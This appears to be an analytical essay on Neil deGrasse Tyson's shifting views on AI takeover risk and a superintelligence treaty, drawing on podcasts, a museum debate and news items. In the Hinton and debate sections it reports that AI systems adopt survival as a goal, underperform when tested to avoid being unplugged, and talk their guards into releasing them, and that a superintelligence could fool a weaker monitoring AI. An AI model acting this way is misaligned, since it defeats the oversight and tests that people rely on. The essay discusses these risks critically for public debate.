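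Tyson closed the episode with a speech about wisdom, in which he compared technology to a horse that runs wild without a harness but does what its owner needs with one. Unlike a knife, a horse has a will of its own, so it is a better comparison for an AI with goals. But people can harness horses because people are cleverer, and in 2018 Tyson had compared humans facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees. He also asked whether the present moment was different from earlier ones, and answered, "I don't know." In 2023 he had resisted the urge to say that it was different.

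### The best case for absorption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop a much fuller version of the absorption view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and object to treating AI as if it were a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

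The case depends on the difference between inventing something and putting it to use. Even if an AI reads medical scans better than any doctor, a hospital still has to test it on its own patients, settle who is liable for errors and teach its staff when to overrule it. A better model doesn't speed up these steps. Factories gained little from electricity until owners rearranged their buildings around many small motors, which took decades. Such delays give people time to notice and correct mistakes.

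Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but argue that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in capabilities. Many AI executives, they say, believe instead that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks. They also say that institutions need serious reform, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defense against AI's risks. In their view, society must do a great deal of work to absorb AI, whereas Tyson often spoke as if this would happen by itself.

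The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's view and attributes its popularity mainly to people's wish that it were true. That might explain why people believe it, but it isn't evidence that the view is false. A better objection is that bottlenecks slow the uses of AI that people choose. A hospital can refuse to buy a system, but a system that acts against people's wishes doesn't need the hospital's approval. The most capable models also exist first inside the companies that build them, where fewer outsiders can slow them down. Slow adoption would still help, because less of the economy would already be under AI's control if a system went rogue.

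### Will new jobs always appear?

Tyson's example of buggy whips shows that work can disappear without leaving people permanently idle. His other evidence, that a record number of people have jobs, is weaker. That number is a record partly because the population is too, so it doesn't show that technology creates enough work for the people it displaces.

New work appeared in the past because people could still do things that machines could not. Machines took over lifting, and people moved to jobs that needed judgment. AGI would by definition be able to do most such work, so it could take many of the new jobs too. The whip makers found other work, but the horses mostly did not, because engines could do almost everything people had kept horses for. Omohundro told Tyson that AI was "the biggest change to humanity and to the planet ever", and if he is right, earlier technologies are a poor guide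 to its effects.

Even if Tyson is right about jobs, that tells us little about takeover, because people could keep control or lose it to AI whether or not most of them had jobs.

### Coffee makers, cars and agents

Giving a program access only to what it needs is standard practice in computer security, and it suits the machines in Tyson's example. A coffee maker with no connection to the car cannot steer it no matter how it malfunctions, so this precaution works even if nobody understands or trusts the machine.

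The rule is much harder to apply to general-purpose agents, which are useful because they cross such boundaries. An assistant that books a trip needs the user's calendar, email and bank card. *Dear Neil deGrasse Tyson, You're Wrong About the Singularity*, a reply to the Becker episode from the podcast Things I Know Nothing About, makes the related point that AI has been growing more general. By 2026 people were discussing agents that could take on whole projects. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) questioned one such claim and stressed the importance of independent evaluation. Agents that attempt to write an operating system are already far more general than the coffee maker, even if it is reasonable to doubt how well they perform.

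Firewalls can still reduce the danger. A developer can have an agent work on copies of files, block payments and require a person to approve any irreversible step. But each barrier slows the agent, and the commercial pressure that Omohundro described gives companies a reason to remove it. The barrier must also withstand the system it contains. Tyson had accepted in 2018 that a superintelligence could persuade someone to let it out of a box, and he did not explain in 2023 why the people in charge of a firewall would be harder to persuade.

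### Where growth levels off

Becker is right that nothing can keep doubling forever, but that doesn't show when AI will stop improving. Suppose some measure of AI's ability starts at 1 and doubles every period, reaching 32 after five periods. An S-curve grows at almost the same rate at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is *K*, the curve's value after *t* periods is *K* / (1 + (*K* - 1)/2^*t*). With a ceiling of 1,000, it reaches 1,000 / (1 + 999/32), or about 31, after five periods.

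| Periods | Doubling without limit | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

After five periods the results differ by about 3%, which ordinary measurement error could hide. Someone with only that much data could not tell whether the ceiling was 1,000 or 10,000, or whether there was a ceiling at all.

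They also could not tell whether the ceiling lay above human ability. If people score 100 on this scale, AI with a ceiling of 1,000 overtakes them before the seventh period ends, almost as soon as it would with no ceiling. If people score 5,000, AI with the 1,000 ceiling never catches up, but AI with a ceiling of 10,000 catches up during the fourteenth period. Growth levels off under both ceilings, so knowing that it must level off somewhere is no reason to expect AI to stay below human ability.

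Becker points out that nobody can make a silicon transistor smaller than a silicon atom. That limits one component, and Tyson's point about efficiency was a fair reply. Things I Know Nothing About credits Tyson with several arguments that were really Becker's, but its answer to this one is good. One technology's S-curve can begin before the previous one flattens, and computers aren't subject to the biological limits on human brains that Tegmark described to Tyson in 2018. Still, nobody can guarantee that the next S-curve will begin before the current one flattens.

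Becker's stronger argument is that intelligence is not one number, so the vertical axis of any such graph is partly invented. This counts equally against extending the curve to a singularity and to a harmless plateau. The argument doesn't rule out superintelligence in Soares's sense, because a machine could overtake people at planning, persuasion and programming one skill at a time.

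## In 2026: ban superintelligence, keep the rest of AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told Tyson in a StarTalk interview that he expects AI to overtake people that way, one area after another until it is better than them at everything. The Singju Post (2026) published a transcript on 28 February, less than three weeks before the Asimov debate.

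Tyson's co-host Gary O'Reilly suggested that programmers could put whatever biases they liked into an AI, since people write its code. Hinton disagreed, because the code only specifies how the network adjusts its connections in response to data. Training produces about a trillion numbers, and "nobody quite knows how they work". Tyson asked how anyone would install a guardrail in such a system. Hinton said that companies pay people, not very well, to rate a model's answers, and then train the model on the ratings. He compared this to writing a huge program full of bugs and then trying to fix them all, and added that anyone who obtains the numbers can quickly undo the work. When O'Reilly asked for a better approach, Hinton said that nobody had one.

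Hinton also said that AI agents that can set their own sub-goals soon adopt survival as one. This is instrumental convergence again, but Hinton described it as something present systems already do. He added that an AI may act dumb when it senses a test, which he calls the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner during emissions tests. The summary in StarTalk's *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton* gives the motive as avoiding being unplugged. Hinton was vaguer about the motive on air, and a model can behave differently under test without any plan to hide its abilities. In either case, tests could understate a system's abilities.

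O'Reilly then raised the old question of unplugging AI. Hinton answered that AI was already almost as good as a person at persuading people, and would soon be better. Tyson said he had been through "a little evolution" on this. A few years earlier, he had thought he could lock the AI in a box. Then he imagined it telling him that it had found a cure for a sick relative and only had to tell the doctors. That might be true or false, he said, but if the AI was convincing, "I'm letting them out of the box."

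This is a better example than the banana he used in 2018, because the person guarding the box doesn't have to be greedy or stupid. The cure might be real, and someone might die if the guard refuses to listen. Tyson presented the idea as his own reflection and didn't mention the podcast that had prompted it. Hinton agreed, and compared people to a class of three-year-olds who employ an adult. The adult could take charge by promising them free candy for a week.

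Hinton compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, where each yard removes a fixed fraction of the light. If 100 yards of fog let through 1% of the light, 200 yards let through 1% of that 1%, so a driver may see one car clearly and miss another twice as far away. He said exponential progress likewise lets people see a few years ahead but almost nothing beyond that. Tyson objected that this assumes the growth will stay exponential. Hinton replied that ten years earlier, even enthusiasts like him had failed to predict today's chatbots. That failure is a reason to doubt any promise that superintelligence is far off, though it doesn't prove that it is near.

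Tyson also hoped that some kinds of discovery would be left to people, since he can walk on a beach and find a new mollusk, while an AI knows only what somebody has put online. He asked whether AI would ever come up with a new theory of the universe. Hinton thought it would, and Tyson replied, "That's not the answer I wanted from you."

### Soares, Schmidt and Rush

Soares put his case to a sold-out house at the American Museum of Natural History. Besides the argument about indifference, he had a new one about the companies' safety work, which appears in full in the museum's transcript. In his analogy, engineers are building a nuclear power plant in your town, and you ask why they expect energy and not a meltdown. They answer that they have two excellent teams, one trying to find out what is going on inside the reactor and the other measuring whether it is currently exploding. Soares said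 the two largest areas of AI safety work are like these teams. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, and evaluations try to measure how dangerous it is.

Schmidt said that new abilities emerge in these systems that nobody knows how to test for, so companies release a model, find its faults and fix them quickly. The only way to avoid this would be to ban larger models, which he thought would stop all progress. Soares accepted that nobody can test for everything in advance. He said that finding problems afterwards is fine while the machines are "a lot dumber than the humans", but not when a mistake can leave nobody able to correct it.

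Latanya Sweeney, whose Harvard students test companies' products, doubted that companies repair even ordinary harms well. After Facebook promised to stop its advertising system from discriminating in housing, she said, her students found that the fix was worse than the original. Schmidt objected that he had been talking about language models and she had not. Her example still counts against his confidence that press criticism and the law will make a company fix its product.

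He also told the panel that "shareholder value is destroyed when all humans are dead". This gives every company a reason to avoid a catastrophe, but one that expects its rivals to go ahead may see little point in holding back. Soares said people at the AI companies reason this way, believing there is a good chance the technology kills everybody but that it is better for them to build it than for someone else to.

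Tyson asked Schmidt whether he was calm only because people had predicted the end of the world so often and been wrong. When Schmidt said that other AI would control AI, Tyson asked, "What could go wrong?" One risk is that the controlling system has hidden faults of its own. A weaker and better understood system might be easier to trust, but it would also be easier for a superintelligence to fool.

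Tyson asked Rush how she would program agency into an AI, "like the Terminator". She took agency to mean "persistent, self-motivated goal-oriented behavior" and saw none in current models. On interpretability, she said the equation behind a model is known but would fill a mile-high stack of paper, and the difficulty is explaining it in human terms. Her doubt about agency is a useful check on loose claims about what a chatbot wants. But when Tyson asked her to describe 2030, she expected assistants to go from answering questions to following instructions more like "achieve this objective". The assistant would then have to choose the steps toward an objective that a person still sets.

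In 2023, Tyson had used the vanished makers of buggy whips to argue that new jobs replace old ones. In 2026, he contrasted them with AI, which he told Soares seemed to be moving faster than society could respond, and he asked about "an entire class of unemployed people". Soares agreed that job losses were a real problem, but said he was looking at a different one. People who disagree about automation "don't want to die to a rogue superintelligence", he said, and he asked them to unite on that issue. Tyson thought the panel had "good agreement on that one".

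### The closing speech

Tyson began his summing-up with machines that had once amazed him. He used to think no computer would ever play chess as well as people. When Apple advertised its voice assistant Siri with the film director Martin Scorsese, he thought the future had arrived, but now nobody talks about Siri as AI. People let GPS choose the route to their grandmother's house and don't write to Congress about it. "Every one of these incremental advances in AI, we absorb," he said, and he expected many more such advances by 2030.

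He made this argument in 2023, and the history in it is sound. But all the examples are narrow AI, and anyone can safely ignore a navigation app or lose a game of chess. They are good evidence that people will get used to more tools like these, but very little evidence about a machine more intelligent than its owners.

Tyson made that exception himself. He called AGI a frontier "that may be dangerous" and said the AI that "transcends all of our intelligence" might be closer than people think. Then he said, "I have to agree with Nate [Soares]." He gave no argument of his own for why such a machine would be lethal, so he was accepting Soares's. He also followed Soares in separating superintelligence from other AI. Soares had said a few minutes earlier that a treaty need not stop self-driving cars, drug discovery or even autonomous weapons.

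Tyson added a comparison to the Cold War, when mutual assured destruction meant that any nuclear attack would destroy the attacker too. In his account, the realization that "everybody dies" led the two sides to negotiate over regulating and reducing their weapons. He therefore had "some confidence" that people would do the same about AI as its dangers became "more and more real".

The museum's punctuation attributes the most famous lines of the speech to those future negotiators. Tyson predicts that they will come to the table and say that the world should keep the rest of AI, with its new medicines and technologies, "But that branch of AI is lethal", and "No one should build it." He then adds in his own voice, "And everyone needs to agree to that by treaty."

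So Tyson both predicts that leaders will negotiate and recommends that they do. He almost certainly means the recommendation, because he had just sided with Soares and he calls for the treaty outright. The prediction is much less certain, but the recommendation doesn't depend on it. He ended with the science-fiction writer Ray Bradbury, who told a reader that he wrote about apocalyptic futures "so you know to avoid them". That fits the recommendation better than the prediction, since a warning does no good if people trust somebody else to heed it.

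As the clip spread online, the quotation lost its original framing. TechRadar presented "That branch of AI is lethal" as Tyson's direct warning, which is fair to his view but not quite to how he said it. It also quotes him as calling treaties "the best we have as humans", while the museum's transcript reads "the best we have is humans". TechRadar's version makes more sense. Its writer objected that AI is software, which easily crosses borders. That is true of a finished model, which anyone can copy, but less true of training the largest models, which requires enormous data centers. A treaty against building superintelligence would apply at the training stage.

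### What MAD depended on

Tyson had tried out the comparison on Hinton. Hinton argued that rival countries cooperate when their interests align, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid a nuclear war. He said that governments' interests conflict over fake election videos and cyberattacks, but that none of them wants AI to take control from people. Tyson called this "the AI version of nuclear winter", the theory that soot from burning cities and forests would block out the sun and leave no winner. O'Reilly added the phrase "mutually assured destruction". Tyson then objected that a leader who belongs to a death cult might not mind if everybody died, a difficulty he left out of his speech in March.

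The comparison with MAD also has more ordinary problems. MAD helped bring about negotiations, but the combined American and Soviet arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s, about two decades after each side became able to destroy the other. The treaties also left both countries with thousands of warheads. MAD deters an attack because both sides keep their weapons, whereas Tyson wants nobody to have superintelligence.

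The two sides could also see each other's missiles, and satellites could count the silos. In Tyson's telling, the Soviet Union launches them "and we see that, and we retaliate". Data centers are just as visible from above, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or running a chatbot. Inspectors would have to look at how companies use the chips, and Hinton's Volkswagen effect would make it hard to judge a finished system by testing it.

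Countries also have a stronger incentive to go first with superintelligence than with a nuclear attack, because the first to build it may expect to win, while a country that launched a nuclear attack could expect to be destroyed in return. Tyson had seen this problem in a military setting when he asked Hinton whether an enemy that let AI kill without human approval would have "a timing advantage", and Hinton said it would.

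A made-up example shows how much depends on what governments believe. Suppose each country values being first with a superintelligence it can control at +10, and its rival being first at -5. A takeover is worth -100 to both, and is equally likely whether one country builds or both do. If both build and no takeover follows, each has an even chance of being first, which is worth 2.5 on average.

| Country's choice | Rival refrains, 5% risk of takeover | Rival builds, 5% risk | Rival refrains, 20% risk | Rival builds, 20% risk |
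|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | -9.75 | 0 | -24 |
| Build | 4.5 | -2.6 | -12 | -18 |

At a 5% risk, a country does better by building superintelligence whatever its rival does, so neither would keep to a treaty without some penalty for breaking it. Once the risk passes 1 in 11 (about 9%), a country no longer gains by building while its rival refrains, so at 20% it does better to refrain as long as the rival does too. But even at 20%, a country that thinks its rival is cheating does better by joining the race, unless joining makes the race so careless that the risk rises above about 26%.

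With these numbers, a treaty holds only if both governments believe the danger is large and both can check that the other has stopped. MAD met the first condition because nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb does. Tyson's panel disagreed about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Soares was sure it would be lethal, while Schmidt was sure people could contain it. A government that believes Schmidt falls in the left half of the table.

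Hinton appealed to common interests when he told Tyson that if the Chinese discovered how to stop AI from ever wanting to take over, they would tell the Americans at once. That is plausible, because they would lose little by sharing a safety method. But it doesn't settle this question, because they could lose a great deal by giving up a chance to be first.

Schmidt has drawn on the Cold War for a different plan. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, he suggests that states could deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. A state that saw a rival pulling ahead could start with cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. It removes the reward for going first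 and doesn't require a treaty. But each state would still need to see what its rivals are building, and an attack on a data center could start the kind of war that mutual assured destruction was supposed to prevent. Schmidt mentioned on stage that he had written papers about superintelligence but didn't describe this plan.

### Easier than nuclear arms control?

Soares told the audience that stopping the race to superintelligence would be "easier than nuclear arms control". He had already argued for a joint halt by the United States, China and other countries in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast with the Carnegie Endowment's Jon Bateman. His comparison with arms control has some merit. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so no country would have to give one up. The preparations are also hard to hide. Kate Crawford told the panel that the big technology companies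 were spending $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is nearly 20 times what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money ($36 billion).

The same spending gives the companies a reason to resist a treaty, since they want a return on it. Hinton told Tyson that AI has a "huge upside", while atom bombs are good for little except destroying things. Better training methods could also let a smaller data center do what only the largest can do now, so a treaty's limits would need constant revision.

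The ban on chemical weapons, one of the agreements TechRadar mentions, may be a closer precedent than MAD. It forbids the weapons but lets the chemical industry carry on under inspection, much as Tyson wants to forbid one branch of AI and keep the rest. Chemists can usually tell which compounds are weapons, but the same general-purpose AI model might help design a medicine and also be a step towards superintelligence, so somebody would have to decide how capable a model could be before it was banned.

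Campaigners had already proposed a similar division. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute asks for controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education, but not for superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*. Soares also allowed for an exception when he spoke of banning smarter-than-human AI built with "anything remotely like the modern technology", but Tyson said "No one should build it" without any such condition.

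Tyson had objected to the institute's earlier call for a pause, saying that a letter would not stop other countries. His treaty addresses that objection, but it is less clear who would negotiate it. During the debate, he called Congress's past decisions about technology "disastrous", because its members didn't understand the subject.

No treaty bans superintelligence. President Trump has told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Such an agreement would be much less than the ban Tyson asked for.

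### From May to September

StarTalk returned to AI in May with Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer. A transcript of the episode, *StarTalk* (Pangambam S, 2026), introduces its theme as seeing AI "as a human collaboration rather than an independent creature". Lanier's view is a good reminder that people supply the data and make the decisions. It is a weaker answer to Soares, because a collaboration can also produce something that none of its members intended or can control.

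At the end of August, Tyson appeared on Fox News Saturday Night, where the panel speculated about whether technology could surpass human intelligence. *Neil deGrasse Tyson* (Addvensky, 2026) announced the segment under the headline "Get AI To Solve Its Own Problem". The wording is Fox's, but Tyson had already suggested to Hinton that people tell AI to fix its own demand for energy if it wanted there to be more of it. Hinton answered that AI developing better AI is what people call the singularity, and that many expect a runaway process. Tyson asked, "Oh, in what way would that be bad?" Schmidt also drew his red line at AI that improves itself. An AI that designs a more efficient solar panel is a useful tool, but one that redesigns itself could lead to the superintelligence that Tyson wants to ban.

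He spoke about takeover again on 17 September, when a reporter stopped him in New York to ask about whistleblowers who thought AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026) quotes only a few phrases and paraphrases the rest. Tyson acknowledged the "risk of taking us all over" but said AI did more good than bad, and people should not give up all of it because of the danger. He wanted guardrails at its "edge", and called on world leaders and the heads of AI companies to prevent a "mutual assured destruction scenario".

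In March, Tyson had described MAD as the realization that would bring leaders to their senses, but in September he treated it as the disaster they had to prevent. The "edge" is probably the frontier he had described at the museum, so he was still separating superintelligence from the rest of AI. But guardrails normally let development continue, and the phrases TMZ quotes include neither a ban nor a treaty. He may have been shortening the same position for a reporter on the street. If he meant that companies could build superintelligence as long as they added safeguards, he had retreated from "No one should build it" to something close to Schmidt's view, seven months after Hinton told him that nobody knew how to make such safeguards work.
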